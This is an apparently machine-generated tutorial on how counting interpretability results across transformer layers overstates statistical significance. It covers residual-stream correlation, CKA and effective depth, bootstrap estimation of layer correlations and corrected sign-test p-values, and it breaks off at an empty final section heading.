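# Testing interpretability results across correlated transformer layers

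## Layers, probes, steering and the assumption behind a sign test

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network while it produces an output. Most of the work on language models concerns transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similarly built layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that researchers often use, has 32 layers; GPT-3 had 96. A measurement that works at one layer is easy to repeat at the others, so many papers report how many layers showed the same result. When a result holds at 24 of 32 layers, those 32 layers often amount to far fewer than 32 independent observations, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information and researchers score all of them on the same examples. The statistical problem is to work out how much evidence such a count provides.

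### What a layer does

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own sum.

A layer is one transformer block. It has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its own output to the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at some position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, then

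$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Following this back to the token's starting vector $h_0$ gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j).$$

The vectors after layers 20 and 21 therefore share the starting vector and the outputs of 20 layers, and differ only by what layer 21 added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A layer could in principle add something large enough to outweigh everything before it, so the formula alone does not determine how similar adjacent vectors are. However, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports low statistical independence between adjacent layers, both in trained models and in models with random weights.

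The feed-forward part works on each token position separately. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at one position and adds a transformed version of it at another. At the word "she", for instance, a head might bring in information from a name earlier in the sentence. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads as independent because no head uses the output of another head in the same layer. This does not make their outputs statistically independent, since all the heads in a layer take the same residual stream as input.

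### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, follow a typical recipe. They take texts with a yes-or-no label, such as true and false answers or positive and negative reviews, run the model on each text and save the residual stream vector $h$ at the last token after one chosen layer. They then compute a direction, a vector $w$, such that the score $w^\top h$ is high for texts with the property and low for texts without it. The simplest choice of $w$ is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. A better classifier usually also gives less weight to directions in which the texts within each group vary a lot.

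Researchers score the probe on texts they did not use to fit it. Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe classifies correctly. AUC, the area under the ROC curve (some papers write AUROC), is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC needs no cut-off between yes and no. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages.

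A high AUC is evidence that the information is present at that layer. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on that information, researchers intervene. A steering vector is a direction they add to the residual stream at some layer, while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker replace $h$ by $h + a\|h\|w$, where $w$ has length 1 and $a$ sets the steering strength. Their score is the change in behaviour, measured for sentiment as the shift in odds from negative words to positive ones, and for truthfulness as the increase in the margin between the true answer and the best false one.

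A strong enough push changes almost anything, so the comparison holds each direction's side effect equal, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. At an equal side effect, the best probe direction for truthfulness moved the answer margin only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. A method that scores higher on probing at every layer may therefore score lower on steering, so claims about probing and steering need separate evidence.

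When a researcher adds a vector at one layer, every later layer applies non-linear functions to the altered stream, so the resulting change is generally no longer the original vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against loose talk of a "linear" residual stream. Steering at layer 14 and steering at layer 15 still share most of their later processing, since in a 32-layer model layers 16 to 32 process the result of both. This is a reason to expect steering scores at adjacent layers to move together too.

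### Layer profiles

Repeating one measurement at every layer gives a list of scores, the layer profile. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports one for a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes, so that chance is 0.5) is 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 through layer 76. Counting the layers that score above 0.8 would count that one plateau repeatedly.

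A natural way to compare two methods is to plot their profiles together. *RAPTOR* (2026) does this for five probing methods in 36 combinations of model and dataset, averaging each curve over five random seeds. Two such curves are easy to summarize as the fraction of layers at which one method is ahead. *The Reference Matters* (2026) calls this fraction the "win rate" and reports 100% for its method on three image networks and 82.7% on a fourth. Its probes take a network's weights as input instead of its activations, but the measure is of the same kind.

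A plain fraction of layers is fine there, because the purpose is to show that the method does well even when the user picks the wrong layer. A user can see from it at how many layers the choice of method would have gone wrong. Treating the number of layers as a sample size is a problem, however. Sadeghi and Becker find their main result, that steering favours directions closer to the difference of averages than probing does, at 59 of 60 combinations, which cover ten depths in each of three models for each of two concepts. The result is impressively regular, but it comes from only three models.

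### p-values and pseudoreplication

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, such as that method A is no better than method B. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Calculating a p-value requires knowing how much results vary by chance, and most textbook formulas derive that variation by assuming that the observations are independent. Two observations are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other. The unit of observation is whatever the test assumes is repeated independently, such as a prompt, a random seed or a model.

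In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) named the error of using the wrong unit of analysis. In one of his examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves on the bottom of a lake decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. The ecologist fills sixteen net bags with leaves and places eight at a single spot at each depth. A month later, the ecologist weighs what is left and runs a test with eight observations per depth.

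The test may well come out significant, and the difference may be real, but it is a difference between two spots, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. For a claim about depth, the unit is the location, and each depth has only one. The extra bags only measure each location more precisely. Treating them as eight separate tests of the claim is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units.

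Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies in ecology and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. He also explained that when an analyst sets a test's false-alarm rate at 5%, the true rate is 5% only if the errors are independent. Otherwise the true rate differs from 5% by an unknown amount.

The same thing happens in computing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network experiment with a million data packets from a single run, which count as one replication. In interpretability, the repeated measurements are often answers to the same prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, together with its paraphrases and all the model's answers to it, as one cluster, because those answers share the prompt's topic and difficulty. Counting the answers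 separately doesn't change the estimated effect, but it divides the standard error by roughly the square root of the number of repetitions. With a hundred near-identical answers per prompt, the error bar is about ten times too short. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) applies the term pseudoreplication to attention heads, because heads in the same layer share their inputs.

### The sign test, and 24 layers out of 32

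The sign test is about the simplest significance test. For each unit, the analyst records only which of two conditions did better, drops the ties, and then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided. The test does not use the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) applies the sign test to a sensible unit, the individual problem. The paper compares a steered model with the unsteered one on 5,000 mathematics problems. Steering turned 134 wrong answers into right ones and 86 right answers into wrong ones. The test ignores the other 4,780 problems, which did not change. If steering were as likely to break an answer as to fix one, a split at least as uneven as 134 to 86, in either direction, would occur with probability 0.0015. This calculation treats the 220 changed answers as independent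 coin flips, which is at least plausible because each comes from a separate problem. Even questions may not be independent, however. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs a similar test over questions and notes that its p-values do not account for dependence among questions from the same scenario.

Now put layers in the place of problems. Suppose A and B are two ways of training a probe, and a researcher compares their AUC on the same held-out statements at every layer of a 32-layer model. A is ahead at 24 layers and B at 8. Under the null hypothesis each layer is as likely to favour B as A. If the layers are also independent, every one of the $2^{32}$ possible sequences of wins and losses has the same probability, and the chance that $K$, the number of layers favouring A, is 24 or more is the share of sequences with at least 24 wins:

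$$P(K \ge 24) = \frac{1}{2^{32}} \sum_{k=24}^{32} \binom{32}{k} = \frac{15{,}033{,}173}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296} \approx 0.0035 .$$

Most of the numerator comes from the first term, the 10,518,300 ways of choosing exactly 24 layers out of 32. For comparison, 32 fair coins give 16 heads on average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so 24 heads is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value is one-sided, which assumes the researcher predicted in advance that A would win; without a prediction it doubles to 0.0070. Either value would count as strong evidence in most journals.

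The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 32 layers are independent, like separate coin flips, and they are not. The residual stream after layer 21 is the stream after layer 20 plus one more addition, and both layers are scored on the same statements. If the test set happens to favor method A, A gains at many neighboring layers at once. The average count under the null hypothesis is still 16, but counts far from 16 occur more often than they would if the layers were independent. In the limiting case where all 32 layers are identical, the count can only be 0 or 32, so a count of 24 or more occurs half the time. Real layers fall between independent and identical, so the correct p-value for 24 out of 32 is almost certainly larger than 0.0035, by an amount that depends on how strongly the layers depend on each other.

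The p-value of a sign test can depend heavily on which unit is counted as independent. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), one variant of a method beat another in all 60 trials. If the trials are treated as 60 independent coin flips, the probability of that result is $2^{-60}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-19}$. The paper also groups the trials that share a model and a data seed into 15 blocks, all of which favour the same variant, and reports $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. The evidence is still strong, but the p-value is larger by a factor of $2^{45}$.

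Papers differ in how they handle the correlation between layers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains probes on the separate fields of a bibliographic reference, correlates probe AUC with layer number, and reports a p-value of $3.87 \times 10^{-7}$ for the DOI field, a calculation that assumes the layers are independent observations. Lu (2026) is more careful in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, which tests whether probes for correct answers actually track the model's later judgement of its own answers. The difference in AUC favoured self-judgement in 255 of 280 rows, with one row for each layer of four models in each of two directions of transfer between mathematics and film questions. A sign test on those rows would give a p-value below $10^{-40}$. Lu calls the count descriptive because adjacent layers are not independent observations, and computes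 confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, with the AUC averaged over a fixed band of middle-to-late layers.

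## Measuring how strongly layers depend on each other

Results at different layers are correlated partly because the layers share a residual stream and partly because researchers use the same examples, labels and random seeds at every layer. Sharing examples would make the results correlated even if every layer belonged to a different network.

### Shared examples

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) contains a typical layer sweep. It trains probes for a four-class label on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and scores every layer on the same token positions from the same 720 held-out items. The linear probe's balanced accuracy at layers 3 to 7 is 0.696, 0.697, 0.696, 0.693 and 0.701. Each figure is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.008.

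The seeds change only the probe's initial weights and the order of the training batches, so this standard deviation excludes variation from the choice of the 720 test items. If each item were scored once as right or wrong, an accuracy of 0.7 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/720} \approx 0.017$, more than twice the largest spread between seeds. The layers also largely share this error. An unusually easy test set raises accuracy across the layers, and a mislabeled item counts against every layer whose probe classifies it correctly.

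Separately trained models also represent inputs in related ways. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares five such models on the same inputs, using a measure of agreement that averages zero when the inputs are shuffled. Across the ten pairs of models, agreement averages about 0.64 at the final layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. Part of this agreement presumably comes from similar training data, but the models share no residual stream, so representations can depend on each other without one.

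### How similar the stream stays from layer to layer

A simple model shows how much similarity the addition alone produces. Suppose that every layer adds an update $u_j$ of the same length $c$, that all the updates are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and that the starting vector is small enough to ignore. The stream after layer $\ell$ is then $h_\ell = u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$. For a later layer $m$, the dot product $h_\ell \cdot h_m$ contains only the updates that both sums include, so it equals $\ell c^2$. The two vectors have lengths $c\sqrt{\ell}$ and $c\sqrt{m}$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones, is therefore

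$$\cos(h_\ell, h_m) = \frac{\ell c^2}{c\sqrt{\ell}\; c\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}} .$$

Layers 16 and 17 have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{16/17} \approx 0.97$, and layers 8 and 32 have one of 0.50, even though every layer adds something entirely new. A non-negligible starting vector raises the similarity further because every layer shares it.

The cosine compares two vectors for one text. To compare two layers over a whole set of texts, researchers often use linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). Let $H$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ texts, holding that text's activations at one layer, and let $H'$ be the same table for another layer. After subtracting each column's average,

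$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top}H\|_F\,\|H'^{\top}H'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent and more intuitive way to compute it. For each layer, take the dot product of every pair of texts, which gives an $n \times n$ table of how the texts relate to each other, and then take the cosine between the two tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the two layers arrange the texts identically, even if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

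In the simple model, suppose the updates at every layer have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over texts, and updates at different layers are uncorrelated. Then $h_\ell$ has covariance $\ell\Sigma$, $h_m$ has covariance $m\Sigma$, and the covariance between them is $\ell\Sigma$. The formula gives $\ell^2/(\ell m) = \ell/m$, which is the square of the cosine. This is 0.94 for layers 16 and 17, and 0.25 for layers 8 and 32.

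CKA ignores rotations, so a high value does not prove that each coordinate correlates with itself from one layer to the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured this correlation directly by running 1,000 texts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, they computed the correlation across texts between its value at one point and its value half a layer later. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

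### The effective depth of sixteen models

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* condenses all the CKA values between a model's layers into one number. For a model with $L$ layers, let $C_{\ell m}$ be the CKA between layers $\ell$ and $m$, so that $C_{\ell\ell} = 1$. The effective depth is 1 divided by the average entry of this $L \times L$ table:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell,m} C_{\ell m}} .$$

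It equals $L$ when all the CKA values between different layers are 0, and 1 when they are all 1. The paper computes the same number by averaging the CKA at each distance between layers and weighting each average by the number of layer pairs that far apart.

The simple model provides a reference value. Its CKA table has entries $\ell/m$, which add up to $L(L+1)/2$, so that

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1} .$$

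This is less than 2 for any number of layers. A stack of 32 layers that each add something new has an effective depth of 1.94.

The measurements cover sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers. Each model was run on 10,000 passages of educational web text, and its residual stream was averaged over the tokens of each passage. Among models with 7 billion parameters or more, effective depth ranges from 1.15 to 2.30. The table shows six of the sixteen models, and its fourth column is 1 divided by the effective depth.

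| Model | Layers | CKA of adjacent layers | Average CKA, all pairs | Effective depth | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

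Fifteen of the sixteen models have effective depths about 20 to 44% below the reference, so their layers are even more alike than the simple model predicts. This is mainly because real updates are correlated. The CKA between the updates of adjacent layers is zero in the simple model, but 0.60 to 0.85 in six models for which the paper reports it. Neither the starting vector nor the unequal sizes of the updates accounts for the gap. A reference that also includes the measured similarity of the updates predicts effective depths lower than the real ones.

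Gemma-3-12b is the only model above its reference, because its first token distorts the average over tokens. In many transformers, the stream's vector at the first token can become far longer than at other tokens (the ratio peaks at about 310 in Llama-3.1-8B). Rescaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging puts Gemma 34% below its reference and leaves all sixteen models below theirs. Removing the single direction with the most variance at each layer has the same result.

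Effective depth ranges from 1 to the number of layers, and training changes it only slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it goes from about 1.1 with random weights to 1.5 after training. The paper also describes training a small 12-layer transformer while shrinking the part of the stream that each sublayer passes on. Shrinking it to 75% made no difference to effective depth. Shrinking it to 50% or 25% raised effective depth, but the network then learned almost nothing beyond how often each character occurs.

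According to the paper, a figure like 1.47 is not a strict effective sample size, so it should not be used as the number of independent layers in a sign test. The formula comes from time series analysis, where it gives the number of independent observations that a correlated series is worth. It assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout, which the layers of a trained model do not. The formula also needs the correlation between test results, whereas CKA measures the similarity of activations. CKA is also biased upward in small samples. When the paper generated 32 layers of unrelated random activations, with 1,024 coordinates and 10,000 samples, the effective depth came out at about 8 instead of 32.

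### Evidence that layers differ

Layers can do different things even when effective depth is low. Pruning studies can typically remove a quarter to a half of a model's layers, far fewer than the 95% or so we would expect if all layers did the same thing. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found that a text's nearest neighbors change with depth, so the residual stream's fine structure can change while its overall shape persists.

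In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether layers use each other's output. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on grade-school math problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later updates much more than skipping one in the second half, although both affected the model's predictions about as strongly. They conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work, each refining the prediction of the next token.

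As with the attention heads of a single layer, this is not the statistical independence a sign test needs. A text that is confusing at layer 60 is probably also confusing at layer 61, whether or not layer 61 uses what layer 60 added.

The separation between CKA and computation also shows up when researchers measure joint computation directly. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compare the update that a layer $j$ makes after an earlier layer $i$ has acted with the update it would make if layer $i$ had been skipped. Writing $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the functions that compute the two updates, the difference is

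$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

For adjacent layers at the end of training, this difference is on average 0.52 to 0.80 times as large as layer $j$'s whole update, depending on the model. So adjacent layers do use each other's output, at least in the seven models of up to 7 billion parameters that Kim and Lim tested. Yet pairs with a higher CKA tend to interact less, with rank correlations between CKA and interaction ranging from −0.19 to −0.66 across the seven models. In the one model whose development Kim and Lim map layer by layer, the interaction is concentrated in the early part of the network, which fits reasonably well with the finding on late layers.

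The $\sqrt{\ell/m}$ rule also depends on the architecture. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) compares ten ways of connecting layers. Some of the newer designs keep several residual streams and mix them at each layer. Others let a layer combine all earlier outputs using input-dependent weights. In two of these designs, the deep layers stay more distinct than in a standard transformer. The experiments used models of at most 1.6 billion parameters, but large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs. An analyst studying such a model has to measure the similarities between layers rather than assume those in the table above.

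### Steering at different layers

Researchers can compare steering vectors from different layers directly, or compare the changes those vectors cause in later layers, and the two comparisons give very different results. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27. For each layer, training changed only the vector and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

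Sinii and colleagues added the layer-14 vector and followed the resulting change through the network. At layer 15, the change had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained for that layer. By layer 20, the cosine with that layer's own vector had fallen to 0.11. Someone who compared only the vectors might conclude that steering at layer 14 and steering at layer 20 are separate experiments.

At the end of the network, however, the changes are alike for all but the last injection layer. Sinii and colleagues took the average change that each vector caused in the stream after the last layer, and compared these changes between injection layers. For any two of layers 0–26, the cosine was at least 0.75, and the effects formed two clusters, layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. The last layer's effect had a cosine of only about 0.21 to the rest. Its vector has no later layers to act through, and mostly makes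 the answer begin with a word such as "To".

The accuracies only partly fit this picture. The unsteered model averaged 14.3% over six mathematics benchmarks, and steering at most layers raised this to between 35 and 40%. Steering at layers 23 and 24, however, reached only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalization step at the start of layer 25, which weakens the effect of vectors added just before it. Layers 23 and 24 belong to the same cluster as their neighbours, so layers with similar average effects on the stream differed by about 15 points in accuracy. These two adjacent layers also fail for the same reason, so treating them as separate failures would count one cause twice.

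### Why similar activations do not settle it

A test over layers needs to account for correlation between the errors in the layers' results. For example, a sample of examples that happens to favour method A at layer 20 might also favour A at layer 21. CKA doesn't measure this correlation, and it can suggest that the errors are more or less correlated than they are.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, while a probe uses a single direction that may account for little of the variance. If layer 15 adds the information about whether a statement is true, probes at layers 14 and 16 can disagree on many statements even if the CKA between those layers is 0.95. Conversely, probes at two distant layers with a low CKA can fail on the same ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

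Comparing two methods changes the correlation between layers, because subtracting one method's accuracy from the other's removes whatever affects both equally. Suppose 80% of the variance in a probe's accuracy across test sets comes from how hard the test set is, and this part is common to both methods and all layers. The remaining 20% is specific to each method and has a correlation of 0.3 between two given layers. Method A's accuracies at those layers then have a correlation of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$. The common part cancels in the difference between A and B, which leaves a correlation of only 0.3. This is the relevant figure for the sign test because the test uses the difference.

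The layer profile, which plots accuracy against layer, does not show the correlation either. Suppose that, on 400 test statements at layer 20, only method A is right on 30 and only method B is right on 20, so A leads by 2.5 percentage points. Layer 21 has the same totals. Each statement scores $+1$ if only A is right, $-1$ if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If 40 of the 50 statements on which the methods differ are the same at both layers, with the same winner, the correlation between the layers' scores is 0.80. If only 10 are the same, it is 0.20. The layer profile is identical in both cases.

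That correlation is the one needed. When a layer's result is an average over $n$ independent examples, $d_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_{i\ell}$, and the probes are fixed, the covariance between two layers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d_\ell, d_m) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(d_{i\ell}, d_{im}).$$

The factor $1/n$ cancels when we convert covariances to correlations, so the correlation between the results at two layers equals the correlation between their scores on individual examples. Testing on more examples makes each layer's result more precise but doesn't make the layers less dependent.

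### Estimating the correlations by resampling

AUC is not a plain average over examples, and many studies also want to allow for the luck of the training set. The bootstrap handles both cases. It imitates drawing new data by sampling from the existing examples with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. For a comparison of methods A and B at every layer, it goes as follows:

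1. Save the activations of every example at every layer, or, if the probes are to stay fixed, just the probe scores.
2. Draw a new sample of $n$ examples with replacement, and use that same sample at every layer and for both methods.
3. Recompute the whole layer profile of differences, $d_1, \dots, d_L$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more, keeping each profile as one row of a table.
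5. Correlate the columns of the table. The entry $R_{\ell m}$ is the correlation, over resamples, between $d_\ell$ and $d_m$.

The analyst needs to use the same sample at every layer, because drawing a fresh sample for each layer makes the correlations come out near zero however dependent the layers are. When several examples belong together, such as paraphrases of one question, the analyst should draw whole groups.

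If the probes stay fixed, the matrix reflects only variation from the choice of test examples. To include variation from the choice of training examples, the analyst also resamples the training set and refits both probes at every layer in each round, keeping the training and test sets separate so that copies of one example never appear in both. With 32 layers, two methods and a thousand rounds, this takes 64,000 fits, which is fast for a difference of averages but slow for a more elaborate classifier. If the fitting depends on a random seed, each round should also use a new seed, assigned to the layers in the same way as in the original study.

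Steering requires one run of the model per prompt, layer and condition, after which the analyst can resample the saved effects without running the model again. Recomputing the steering vectors in each round of resampling would require new runs and, for vectors like those of Sinii and colleagues, new training. Keeping the vectors fixed is usually more practical, but the matrix then reflects only variation from the choice of prompts.

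It is better to correlate the differences $d_\ell$ than their signs. If A wins at a layer in every resample, the sign at that layer is constant, so its correlation with any other layer is undefined.

Kim and Lim put 95% intervals around their measure of joint computation by bootstrapping over groups of adjacent layers. The intervals therefore show how the measure varies with depth in that model, but don't account for the choice of texts. Neighbouring groups of three layers also share two layers, but drawing them separately treats them as independent. The bootstrap for effective depth instead resampled whole passages and recomputed everything from them. The resulting intervals were tiny, running from about 1.47 to 1.48 for Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 passages.

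A correlation between test results is much less precise in a typical probing study, which may have only a few hundred test examples. With 200 examples, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly $(1-0.5^2)/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.05$, and more bootstrap rounds cannot reduce it. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, so some entries in the correlation matrix will be off by about 0.15 by chance. Broad features of the matrix, such as the average correlation at each distance between layers, are more reliable. If the correlation falls towards zero as the distance grows, the dependence is mainly between nearby layers. If it levels off well above zero, distant layers also share a source of correlation, most likely that some examples are hard at every layer.

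The matrix $R$ can also replace CKA in the effective-depth formula. If the differences have about the same variance at every layer, $L^2 / \sum_{\ell,m} R_{\ell m}$ is the effective number of layers for their average. Other summaries use the eigenvalues of $R$. None of these figures includes variation between models, because every row of the bootstrap table comes from the same network.

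## How counts and correlations across layers overstate significance

The p-value of a sign test depends on how far the count of positive layers tends to stray from half by chance, and correlation between layers makes it stray further. An analyst who has estimated the correlations can calculate how wrong the usual p-value is.

### The variance of a count

Take again the comparison of two ways of training a probe, A and B, at $L$ layers. Let $s_\ell$ be 1 if A is ahead at layer $\ell$ and 0 if B is, so that the count is $K = s_1 + \dots + s_L$. Under the null hypothesis each $s_\ell$ is 1 with probability 1/2, which gives it a variance of 1/4. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all $L(L-1)$ ordered pairs. If the correlation between $s_\ell$ and $s_m$ averages $r$ over these pairs, then

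$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \frac{L}{4} + L(L-1)\,\frac{r}{4} = \frac{L}{4}\big(1 + (L-1)r\big).$$

For 32 independent layers, the variance of the count is 8. The formula for the variance multiplies the correlation $r$ by $L-1$, so even a small correlation can increase the variance a lot. With $r = 0.1$, the variance is 32.8, and the standard deviation doubles from 2.8 to 5.7.

The effective number of layers is the number of independent layers for which the share of positive layers, $K/L$, would vary just as much:

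$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, 32 layers are equivalent to 7.8 independent layers. If $r$ stays the same as the model gets deeper, $L_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, so at $r = 0.1$ even a thousand layers would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

The $r$ in these formulas is a correlation between signs, whereas the bootstrap of the previous section gives correlations between the differences $d_\ell$ themselves. A formula of Sheppard's, which Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, quote, connects the two. If two scores are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, both are positive with probability $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. Subtracting 1/4 gives the covariance of the signs, and dividing by their variance of 1/4 gives the correlation

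$$r = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho).$$

A score correlation of 0.5 becomes a sign correlation of 1/3, and 0.9 becomes 0.71. Normality is a reasonable assumption when each $d_\ell$ averages over a few hundred examples. When the score correlations differ between pairs of layers, the analyst should convert each one and then average the results.

### Every pair of layers correlated at 0.5

One case can be solved exactly by hand. Suppose the differences at all 32 layers are jointly normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. We can then write each difference, up to its scale, as $Z + E_\ell$, where $Z$ is shared by all layers, $E_\ell$ is specific to layer $\ell$, and $Z$ and the $E_\ell$ are independent standard normal variables. A is ahead at layer $\ell$ when $E_\ell > -Z$, so $K$ is the number of $E_\ell$ that exceed $-Z$.

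The 33 numbers $-Z, E_1, \dots, E_{32}$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so $-Z$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. Every count from 0 to 32 therefore has the same probability, 1/33. The chance of 24 or more is $9/33 \approx 0.27$, compared with 0.0035 for independent layers. A count of 32 out of 32 has a one-sided p-value of $1/33 \approx 0.03$, whereas the binomial formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$.

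The table shows the same calculation for other correlations, always assuming that every pair of layers is equally correlated.

| Correlation between scores | Correlation between signs | Standard deviation of the count | Effective number of layers | Chance of 24 or more | Chance of all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 32 | 0.0035 | 2.3×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
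| 0.2 | 0.13 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.13 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.1 raises the p-value of 24 positive scores out of 32 above the usual 5% threshold. A unanimous result is less affected, and is still fairly strong evidence at a correlation of 0.2, but extra layers add little to it. Pinasco and colleagues show that the chance of $n$ positive scores out of $n$ shrinks roughly like $n^{1-1/\rho}$, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of halving with each new layer. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 32 layers to 64 lowers the p-value of a unanimous result from 1/33 to 1/65.

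The ordinary sign test also gets worse with more layers. With 32 layers, a count of 22 is the smallest that is significant at the one-sided 5% level. The probability of a count of 22 or more is 0.025 if the layers are independent, but 1/3 if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5. With 80 layers, the smallest significant count is 48, and the false-alarm rate at the same correlation is 33/81, or 41%.

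Replacing $L$ with $L_{\text{eff}}$ in the binomial formula, or using a normal curve with the corrected standard deviation, gives an approximate p-value, because $L_{\text{eff}}$ matches only the variance. In the uniform case, the normal curve gives 0.22 for 24 or more and 0.05 for all 32, whereas the true values are 0.27 and 0.03. The approximation is good enough to see that a result is unremarkable, but it shouldn't be the p-value in a paper.

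### Correlations that fade with distance

The correlation between layers may fade with distance. Suppose the correlation between the differences at two layers is 0.9 raised to the power of the distance between them. Adjacent layers then have a correlation of 0.9, layers five apart 0.59, and layers twenty apart 0.12.

Converting each of these correlations to a sign correlation and summing over all pairs gives the count a standard deviation of 8.8, so the 32 layers are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. A count of 24 is therefore 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, rather than the 2.83 it would be if the layers were independent. The effective number for the average of the differences is even lower, about 2.4, because the differences are more strongly correlated than their signs.

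Under this pattern, extra layers add about one effective layer of evidence for every 13. The correlation can also start near 0.9 between adjacent layers and level off at, say, 0.2 between distant ones. That lower value then limits the effective number of layers in deep models, and an analyst who measured only the correlation between adjacent layers would miss it.

### t-tests, rank tests and combined p-values

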